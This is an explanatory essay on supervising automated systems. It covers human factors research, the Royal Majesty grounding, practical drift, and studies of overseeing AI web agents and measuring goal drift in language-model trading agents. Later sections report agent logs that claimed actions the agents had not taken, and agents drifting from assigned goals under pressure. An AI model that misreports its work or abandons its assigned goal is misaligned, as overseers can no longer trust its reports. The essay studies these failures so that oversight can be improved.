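A watcher may miss a signal because it hardly stands out from the background or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory separates these causes. Suppose normal readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average by 2. A watcher who reports every reading above 1 detects 84 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of normal readings. If the watcher becomes more cautious and reports only readings above 1.5, detection falls to 69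 per cent and false alarms fall to 7 per cent. If the watcher instead becomes less able to tell faults from normal readings, so that a fault seems to raise the average by only 1.5, detection also falls to 69 per cent but false alarms stay at 16 per cent.

In vigilance experiments, false alarms usually decline along with detections. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline in detections often comes from growing caution, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a heavy memory load. Rest or a clearer display may help a tired observer, but won't reduce the caution of someone who has correctly learned that signals are rare. If a reviewer stops raising queries that turn out to be harmless, a manager therefore can't assume the reviewer has improved, because the reviewer may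 just need more evidence before speaking up.

### When the automation usually works

Most supervisors have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation to see how well they noticed an automated monitor's failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) details the main experiment, in which 24 participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and reset any that went out of range. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

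For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people and nine for the other half. For the other participants, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the computer would miss some faults, which they had to catch themselves.

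The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In all eleven later blocks, the people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did not reach the other group's level.

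Parasuraman and his colleagues call this effect complacency. They think people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it, and that every later encounter of the same kind strengthens that opinion. Both groups steered and managed fuel equally well, so the constant group gained nothing measurable by neglecting the gauges. This weakens the objection that the constant group was just following instructions by concentrating on the other tasks.

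When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is a problem for intermittent supervision, because its main purpose is to let people do something else.

Detection rates did not differ significantly between people whose computer missed two faults in every block and those whose computer missed seven, although vigilance research would predict better detection with seven. The experiment divided 24 people among four subgroups, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. In both conditions, the computer was also far less reliable than most real automation. Parasuraman and colleagues suspect that complacency would also limit performance at 99 per cent reliability or more, but they did not test this.

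If the automation catches a fraction $r$ of faults and the supervisor catches a fraction $h$ of the rest, together they miss

$$(1-r)(1-h).$$

Suppose a machine catches 87.5 per cent of faults ($r$) and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of the rest ($h$). Together they miss 2.5 per cent. If a better machine catches 95 per cent, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 40 per cent of the rest, together they miss 3 per cent. An organisation that tested only the machine would wrongly conclude that the system had become safer.

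Short experiments on AI agents are unlikely to show this effect. In Zhou and colleagues' study of checkpoints, the tasks were too short and errors too common for participants to become complacent.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a person who handles only rare failures may be badly prepared for them. She wrote mainly about factories that run continuous processes, such as chemical plants. She argued that designers see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.

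Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. The operator then also has trouble interpreting the results, because a strange response from the plant could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

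The operator also has to work out what is wrong, which requires knowing how the process behaves. People recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop it only by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching alone is not enough. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

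Even an expert needs to know the present state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions about the process, which were more useful than the raw readings. An operator who has to respond at once to an alarm must act without them.

These weaknesses matter most when the operator takes over, because the process is then behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

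If the operator only monitors and calls an expert when necessary, the expert still needs practice, and the operator is left watching for rare faults, which people do badly. An alarm can watch for them instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

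Good automation can also hide a developing fault. When an autopilot compensates for a slow loss of power on one side, the aircraft stays on course and the pilot sees nothing wrong until the autopilot reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual corrections as well as unusual results.

There is less evidence for loss of skill than the argument might suggest. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews it and describes a 1958 experiment in which people learned to hold a model aeroplane level and returned one to two years later. For the first 15 minutes, they did worse than at the end of their training. Other research found that people generally retain tracking skills, such as steering, well and forget step-by-step procedures more readily. Direct evidence from automated work is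 scarce, partly because a proper test would need one group to give up manual work for a long time while another continued it. Supervisors of software or AI agents spend much of their time diagnosing problems and following procedures, so the finding that people retain tracking skills better is not very reassuring there.

### Taking control and understanding the situation

People take over a task more slowly and less well after watching automation do it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem*, using a navigation task and an expert system (a program that recommends or makes decisions) that failed during the experiment. After it failed, people took longer to decide than when they worked entirely by hand, though the delay was smaller if they had been using partial automation. Slow decisions went together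 with low situation awareness, which the researchers attributed to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

Situation awareness means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A driver might notice the turned wheel of a parked car, realise that the car may pull out and prepare to brake. A driver can grab the steering wheel without doing any of this, in a single practised movement. Understanding the situation takes longer because the driver has to look in several places, often more than once. A single glance shows where another car is but not how quickly it is approaching.

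Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, measured these stages in a driving simulator. Twenty people answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. When a hazard was five or ten seconds away, the car asked them to take over. The results were:

| Stage of the takeover | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control with the button or brake | 4.1 seconds on average | 115 metres |
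| Returning to a normal pattern of looking at the road | often more than 20 seconds | over 550 metres |
| Returning to normal steering | up to 30 seconds | over 800 metres |

For 15 to 25 seconds, a driver could be in control of the car without being fully ready to respond to another hazard. The gaze figure probably exaggerates the delay because Schwarz and colleagues averaged each driver's gaze over a running 17-second window. Even if a driver looked up at once, the average could take many seconds to return to normal. The steering data are less affected by this problem, and an earlier simulator study they cite found that drivers could take up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. Schwarz and colleagues did not include a second hazard in this period, so they did not measure how often drivers would have missed one.

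The time people need to take over from an automated system varies with the situation and the warning. In a test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues describe, drivers responded to an urgent alert in just over two seconds, but took 17 seconds when a series of milder warnings came with a countdown. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared the mean times from 129 studies and found that they varied strongly. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, and when they weren't holding a device or doing another visual task. They responded faster to warnings that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect, but drivers were faster once they had experienced a takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that many laboratory results make drivers look faster than they would be without that practice.

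A slower takeover may even be better. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, drivers with more time available generally took longer to take over and performed better. In another experiment, drivers with seven seconds' warning used the extra time to decide what to do, while those with five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

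Averages also conceal the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from the slowest takeovers, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average time also had more variation, so a small increase in the average can come with a much larger increase among the slowest drivers.

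Drivers recover within seconds, but someone who supervises a complicated process may need much longer, and this time counts towards $d$. In the earlier unstable system, a ten-minute delay left 29 minutes between checks. If the supervisor also needs 15 minutes to work out what the system has been doing, only 14 minutes remain. The random walk reached its limit after 25 minutes, so the same total delay of 25 minutes leaves no time between checks. More frequent checks keep the supervisor more up to date and may shorten the delay, so the interval and the delay have to be estimated together.

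### Going back to manual work

One remedy is to have people do the task themselves from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that would be impractical. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019) describes a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which the system temporarily returned a task to some operators. Afterwards, those operators monitored the automation better than people who had the task automated throughout.

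Switching between automated and manual control impairs performance, but perhaps only slightly. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, with one of the tasks automated for the next ten, and then all by hand again. They repeated this sequence four times and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. While a task was automated, people noticed only 25 to 50 per cent of the small deviations the researchers had introduced into it. This figure is rough because it depended on what participants remembered to report afterwards. The automated periods were also too short to show much about the effects of spending months away from a task.

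In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995), six pilots tracked a moving target, and the tracking switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They also managed fuel and monitored instruments by hand. Tracking was significantly better with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones, but the pilots tended to report more mental effort and time pressure. Three of the five who answered the final questionnaire said they could not perform at their best immediately after a return to manual control.

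The length of the cycle had no effect on tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. The difference appeared later, while the pilots were still tracking by hand, so these results do not show that a shorter absence makes it easier to resume a task. The manual and automatic periods in each cycle were equally long, so shorter cycles also meant shorter periods of manual tracking. The pilots may have done better with short cycles because they had less time to tire of tracking. Scallen and colleagues nevertheless warned that very rapid switching disrupts work on several tasks, and recommended a minimum time between changes.

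The timing of handovers also needs to suit the person supervising. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, one car returned control to the driver at fixed intervals, and another did so when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* reports that drivers controlled the car better after the fixed-interval handovers, which were predictable. Handovers triggered by inattention come when the driver is least prepared.

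### Keeping part of the task

The supervisor could instead do some of the work all the time. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people performed the task with different parts automated, and the automation sometimes failed.

Automating the final stage, carrying out the choice, improved performance most while everything worked but made recovery worse after a failure. Automating the choice between options reduced the workload and improved situation awareness, but raised performance only slightly. When people and the computer generated options together, they did significantly worse than either did alone. The part of the job that saves the most effort when automated may therefore be the part that keeps a person ready to take over.

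*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives another example, from a flight simulation with a weapons-targeting task. In the fully automatic version, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. In the partly automatic version, the pilot made the final decision to release it. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task in the partly automatic version than in the fully automatic one.

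Keeping a human step in a process does not necessarily keep people involved. The pilot's decision came at the end of a short sequence and had an immediate result. Someone who clicks "approve" on every action of an AI agent also takes part in each decision, but the click can become a habit that requires no understanding of the action.

### Sharing control or taking turns

In nearly all the arrangements described so far, the person and the machine take turns at a task. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank called this trading control in 1978, and used "sharing" for both working on the same task at once. In a car with haptic shared control, for example, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the computer has calculated. The driver feels the push and can follow or resist it. Advice doesn't count as shared control, because the person still has to decide and act alone. An AI model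 that suggests code for a programmer to accept is giving advice, and an agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then reports back is trading control.

de Winter and colleagues wrote up a debate about these methods that they had held in front of students for ten years. The argument for sharing is that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel never leave the loop. They feel what the automation is doing and can catch its errors as soon as it reaches its limits. They also continue to practise. In a simulator study described in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, haptic shared control improved safety and made steering steadier.

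The case for trading control begins with how small these gains are. In 2011 de Winter and a colleague called the performance benefits of shared control over manual driving "meagre". Supporters of sharing reply that its purpose is to keep the driver involved, not to improve performance. But a driver who has to stay involved can't do anything else. Shared control keeps the fan-out in the earlier formula at one, because each system needs a person's attention the whole time.

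Control can also pass from the person to the machine, as when an emergency braking system takes over because a driver fails to react. Trading control in this direction avoids the human takeover problem, in which a bored person needs time to regain attention, provided that the machine detects the emergency.

Few experiments have compared sharing and trading directly. De Winter and colleagues eventually agreed that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones. This makes sense because a machine can handle nearly everything on an empty motorway, leaving the driver little to contribute, but is more likely to need help without warning on a busier road. They also note that some of the problems of automation may apply to sharing too.

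### Testing whether a supervisor can still take over

Organisations can measure $h$ and $d$ by putting known faults into a simulator or a copy of the system, where they can do no harm. Bainbridge warned against making the real automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Using a copy avoids this problem. Distrust can also make performance worse. In one study she cites, operators did worse with a computer aid because they made all the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

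A useful test could go as follows:

1. Let the supervisor work for a normal length of time, with the usual other duties, before introducing a fault without warning. The first surprise is the most informative, since people take over faster once they have done it before.
2. Record when the supervisor notices the fault, acts, correctly explains the cause and brings the system back within tolerance. A single "response time" would mix these together.
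3. In some runs, stop the simulation, hide the screens and ask what the system was doing, why, and what it would have done next. Researchers use this method to measure situation awareness. During real work, they can ask short questions instead.
4. Give the same fault to someone who does the work by hand. If both struggle, the fault is simply hard to find, and occasional supervision may not be to blame.
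5. Include runs without a fault and count the false alarms. Otherwise a supervisor who reports a problem every time would get a perfect score.
6. Repeat the test with new faults after several months to see whether the supervisor's skill is fading.

The available time has to be long enough for a slow takeover, not just an average one. If the system reaches its tolerance 30 minutes after a check, an average recovery time of 20 minutes is not enough when one person in ten takes 40. Small tests also can't rule out occasional failures. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It takes about 60 trials without a failure to bring that limit down to 5 per cent.

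A coding agent might make a change that passes every automated test but deletes records the program should keep. The programmer supervising it can stop the agent with one keystroke, but has not taken over until he or she can identify the bad change, find the later work that depends on it and repair both.

If people recover too slowly, shorter intervals or regular manual work may help, and the organisation can repeat the test to see whether they do. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, because it gives the person as long as they need to understand the fault. Automatic shutdown suits an agent working on a copy of a project. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs either automation that can keep it stable or a pilot with enough recent practice to do so.

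## What each check should compare the system against

A supervisor can detect an error only if it makes the system differ from whatever they compare it with, so even an alert, well-practised supervisor who makes every check on time can miss a large error. In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* plotted its position every hour for a day and a half, but the ship still ran aground 17 miles from where they thought it was.

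### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. The autopilot steered along a programmed route and used GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS receiver's antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not account for the wind, which was pushing the ship west.

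The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. Nobody had connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot's makers hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot therefore kept the estimated position on the route while the ship moved away from the route.

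The master had ordered his officers to plot the position by hand every hour. They did so by copying the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. If $y$ is the ship's true position and $b_1$ the receiver's error, the receiver shows $y + b_1$. The autopilot steers until this matches the route, $r$, so the ship is really at $r - b_1$. An officer who compares the receiver with the route then finds a difference of

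$$(y + b_1) - r = 0,$$

however large $b_1$ has become. A second instrument with its own error, $b_2$, would instead show a difference of $b_2 - b_1$.

The autopilot's alarm for bad positions had the same fault. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and went off if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable was loose, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed data, so they were nearly identical. The ship drifted by about half a nautical mile an hour on average, so the difference from an accurate independent position would have reached 200 metres in 13 minutes.

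The ship carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS. Officers expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast, which was close enough to expose this error within a few hours. Two officers testified that they compared the systems. One remembered a difference of only about a mile on the second afternoon, when the ship must have been much further off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. After the grounding, Loran-C showed the correct position.

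Company rules required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how. Copying the GPS coordinates every five minutes would have satisfied the rule without revealing any error in them.

That evening the officers had other evidence, which they interpreted to fit the GPS. One saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west, but sun glare kept him from seeing it and he relied on the GPS. Soon after 20:30, lookouts told his successor about red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket, but he took no action. He did not see the next buoy, but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and he again did nothing. The ship grounded at 22:25 on a shoal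 ten miles east of the island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The hourly plots therefore failed because of a shared source, but the accident had other causes too. The NTSB also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts saw. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours, when the usual three metres might have given 40 minutes' warning.

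Extra checks add little when one fault can make them all fail. If each check misses 20 per cent of errors, three independent checks would all miss an error only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if half of each check's misses come from a fault that affects every check, the three together still miss about 10 per cent of errors, and a hundred checks would do hardly any better.

### Comparing with the last check

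The autopilot's alarm had another weakness. Whenever a GPS position passed the test, the autopilot restarted its dead reckoning from that position. Even with separate instruments, an error that grew slowly enough could pass every comparison, because each comparison started from a position that already included the earlier error. People make the same mistake when they compare a system with how it looked at the last check.

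Suppose a system moves 0.4 units between checks, always in the same direction, and the supervisor notices only differences of 1 unit or more. If the supervisor compares the system with its state at the previous check, the difference is always 0.4, so the system still passes at the twelfth check, when it has moved 4.8 units. If the supervisor compares it with its original state, the difference reaches 1.2 at the third check and the supervisor notices it.

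If the system drifts at a rate $v$ and the smallest noticeable difference is $\delta$, comparing each state with the last one reveals the drift only when the interval $T$ satisfies

$$vT \geq \delta.$$

More frequent checks make steady drift harder to see with this method. For a drift of 0.4 units an hour and a noticeable difference of 1, the results are:

| Time between checks | Change since the last check | Found by comparison with the last check | Found by comparison with the original |
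|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | never | after 2.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.4 | never | after 3 hours |
| 2 hours | 0.8 | never | after 4 hours |
| 3 hours | 1.2 | after 3 hours | after 3 hours |

Comparing with an average of the last three checks doesn't solve the problem. In the hourly example, the difference from that average levels off at 0.8. A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if someone keeps recalculating its "normal" mean from recent readings.

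If an AI agent revises a 500-word summary twelve times and makes it 4 per cent longer each time, the summary ends up at about 800 words. An editor who sees only the latest changes may find every one of them reasonable. The editor needs to reread the whole summary against the original request, as well as compare versions to find any sudden mistake and work out when it happened.

### When the standard itself moves

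People can also stop applying a written standard without anyone deciding to change it. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation failed to identify a single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", his term for the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concludes that everyone involved behaved much as one would expect.

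The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained this kind of change more broadly in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, an organisation has to stay within three limits. It goes out of business if it produces too little, exhausts its staff if it demands too much work, and has accidents if it takes too many risks. Pressure to save money and effort pushes it away from the first two limits and towards the third. Managers see costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but neither may know how close they are to an accident.

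A period without accidents is weak evidence that a relaxed standard is safe. Suppose the written procedure leads to an accident once in 10,000 operations and a shortcut does so once in 1,000. The chance of completing 200 operations without an accident is 98 per cent with the procedure and 82 per cent with the shortcut. Staff who take the shortcut 200 times will probably see no accident, even though each operation is ten times as likely to cause one.

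These accounts are easier to apply after an accident than before one. Rasmussen argued that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator can nearly always find a departure from procedure and call it the cause. To show that the departure mattered, the investigator would need to know how often it occurred without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the migration towards the safety limit. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen described can produce this migration, but not that they did so in any particular organisation.

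*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the same shootdown with a model that attributes accidents to inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation. An inspector who follows this model would compare daily practice with the written procedure, as one who follows Snook would, but would also ask whether each level had the means to keep the level below it safe. This could reveal a weakness that had been there from the start.

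Departures from procedure aren't always for the worse. Staff may have found a better method, or the procedure may never have suited the work. Someone who finds a gap between procedure and practice should decide which one to change, because leaving both as they are makes the written standard useless for the next check. Neither Snook's account nor Rasmussen's gives a rate of drift, so we can't use them to determine how often to compare the two.

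### Checking an AI agent's work

People who check AI agents often depend on the agent's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with twelve people. The agent carried out tasks in a web browser through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

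In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but many of the final results were still wrong:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

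The one failed pizza order resembles the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty*. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser held only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

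For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps. A text with citations linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made. Participants then judged finished answers, some of which were wrong:

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
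|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. The flowchart drew attention to the plan, while the specification drew attention to what the user had asked for. But each summary came with different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

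The third study compared a new design, which linked the specification to the full record of the agent's actions, with a version of the ordinary interface. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each, half of them wrong. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new design and 35 out of 48 with the ordinary one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting answers that were right.

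When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary one. This is a moderate effect, but its confidence interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The interval for this effect only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, users of the new design would miss as many errors as users of the ordinary one and be less inclined to look again.

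The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's record, so the user saw a tick even if the agent had recorded a step as complete without completing it. The specification gave people a better reference, but the evidence that its requirements had been met still came from the agent.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that this may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two designs. All the participants worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents, and some said they would check less carefully in everyday life. Ordinary users with the same tasks and agent could therefore have a detection rate lower than the study's figure of about half.

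### When users change their minds

The second and third studies mostly used tasks with a definite answer, but in the first, participants often changed what they wanted as the work progressed. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format after seeing the first result. Three people noticed that the aquarium's prices varied from day to day and disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or only weekend prices.

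These changes complicate the case for a fixed baseline. A user who sees the menu and orders another dish has learned something and changed the goal on purpose. But one participant asked for all the tuna appetizers, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". That may have been a sensible judgement about a trivial task, or the participant may have lowered the standard to match the result. A later reviewer could not tell which without a record of the original request and the reason for accepting less.

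Asking the user about every assumption would take too much time, but unstated assumptions can change the answer. The aquarium charged Washington residents less, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and only two participants noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that agents should ask about the most important decisions and list the smaller ones for the user to review.

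### A procedure for checking

The user should write down the reference before the system starts, in terms someone else could apply. For the aquarium task, it should specify the number of visits, the children's ages, the family's state of residence, which days' prices to use and the official website as the source. It should also say what the agent must do if it can't find a price. An instruction like "Find out how much we would save" leaves the agent to decide all of this, and a reviewer then tends to judge the result by the agent's choices.

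Each check should compare the system against a source that can still be right when the system is wrong. A good way to test a source is to look for a single failure that would cause the same error in both. A loose antenna cable did this to the hourly plots and the system they were meant to check. An agent's summary, its log and a checklist based on the log can all repeat one false entry, so the user should open the basket, the file or the official price list. The source can be much less accurate than the system. Loran-C could be wrong by hundreds of metres and would still have exposed an error of several miles.

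If the sources disagree, the supervisor knows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. A third source can settle the disagreement, as the water depth or a properly identified buoy would have on the *Royal Majesty*. Until the disagreement is settled, the system should stop or move to a safe state if it can, because continuing means trusting one of the sources without a reason.

Each check should compare the system's current state with both the original reference and its state at the last check. When someone deliberately changes the reference, they should record the new version with the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it, and keep the old one. At longer intervals, someone who hasn't been doing the checks should compare the first version of the reference with the latest, because small, approved changes can add up to something that nobody would have approved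 at the start.

### Planting errors to test the check

None of these steps measures how many errors the check finds. One way to measure this is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer reports. Airports test X-ray screeners this way. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, and after the screener responds or lets the bag pass, a message reveals that the weapon wasn't real. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener, and screeners get immediate feedback, which they rarely get in ordinary work when they miss a weapon.

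The same method works for documents, accounts and the output of AI agents. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a batch of work and the reviewer finds 14 of them, along with 7 real ones. The estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, and the estimated number of real errors in the batch is

$$\frac{7}{14/20} = 10,$$

so about three probably remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the manager plants obvious spelling mistakes and the real errors are wrong prices, the estimate will be far too optimistic. Twenty errors also give only a rough figure. At 95 per cent confidence, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

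The planted errors should include the kinds that the check is most likely to miss. In a ship simulator, an instructor could shift the GPS position by two miles and see whether officers detect it from their hourly plots. If they copy the coordinates from the same receiver, they will never detect this fault, however often they plot. To test for slow drift, the instructor could shift the position by a small amount each hour. The results should be separate for each type of error, because a single average would hide a type that the check misses.

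How often the errors appear also matters, because people are more cautious about reporting rare signals. A reviewer who meets a planted error every ten minutes may do better than one who meets a real error once a month. Airport software avoids much of this problem by adding false weapons throughout screeners' normal work, so the detection rate applies to those conditions. A company that plants errors for only one week a year measures how people perform during that week, and complacency can return afterwards.

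Planted errors can do harm if they are left in the work, so the manager needs a complete list of them and has to remove every one, including those the reviewer missed, before anyone uses the work. With an AI agent, the safest place to plant them is in a copy of its finished work, where a false price or a wrong address can't lead to a payment or an email.

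## How AI agents drift during long tasks

At each step of a long task, the language model behind an AI agent receives a record of the task so far and produces the next action. The record contains the agent's standing instructions, messages from users, results from tools and the agent's earlier actions. The model doesn't change during the task, so if it behaves differently at step 200 than at step 2, the cause is usually something in the record.

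To measure drift, researchers need tasks in which they can compare every action with the assigned goal. They define wrong actions in advance and count how often the agent takes them.

### Traders with an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each simulated three-month step, the agent received new share prices and bought or sold stocks. Some stocks served the assigned goal and the rest served a competing one, such as profit, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

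The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in two ways. In the pressure test, the agent worked for 30 steps while receiving news reports and emails that contained arguments for the competing goal but no orders to switch to it. In the switching test, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue the competing goal temporarily, for example to make money first so that the fund could cut emissions later. This phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). The agent then had to notice that the phase was over and work towards its original goal for ten steps.

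The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its score is 0.2. A score of 1 means complete drift. In the switching test, another score measures how many of the wrong stocks the agent has not sold by the end.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case. But even with this stronger prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially in the switching test after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few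 stocks it should have sold.

Across the models, agents drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought. A supervisor who reviews only an agent's new actions would miss part of this drift. Asking the agents about their goal was a fairly good way to detect drift, however. At the end of the hardest test, GPT-4o mini stated a wrong goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

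### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two ran both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. None of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations under 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still did.

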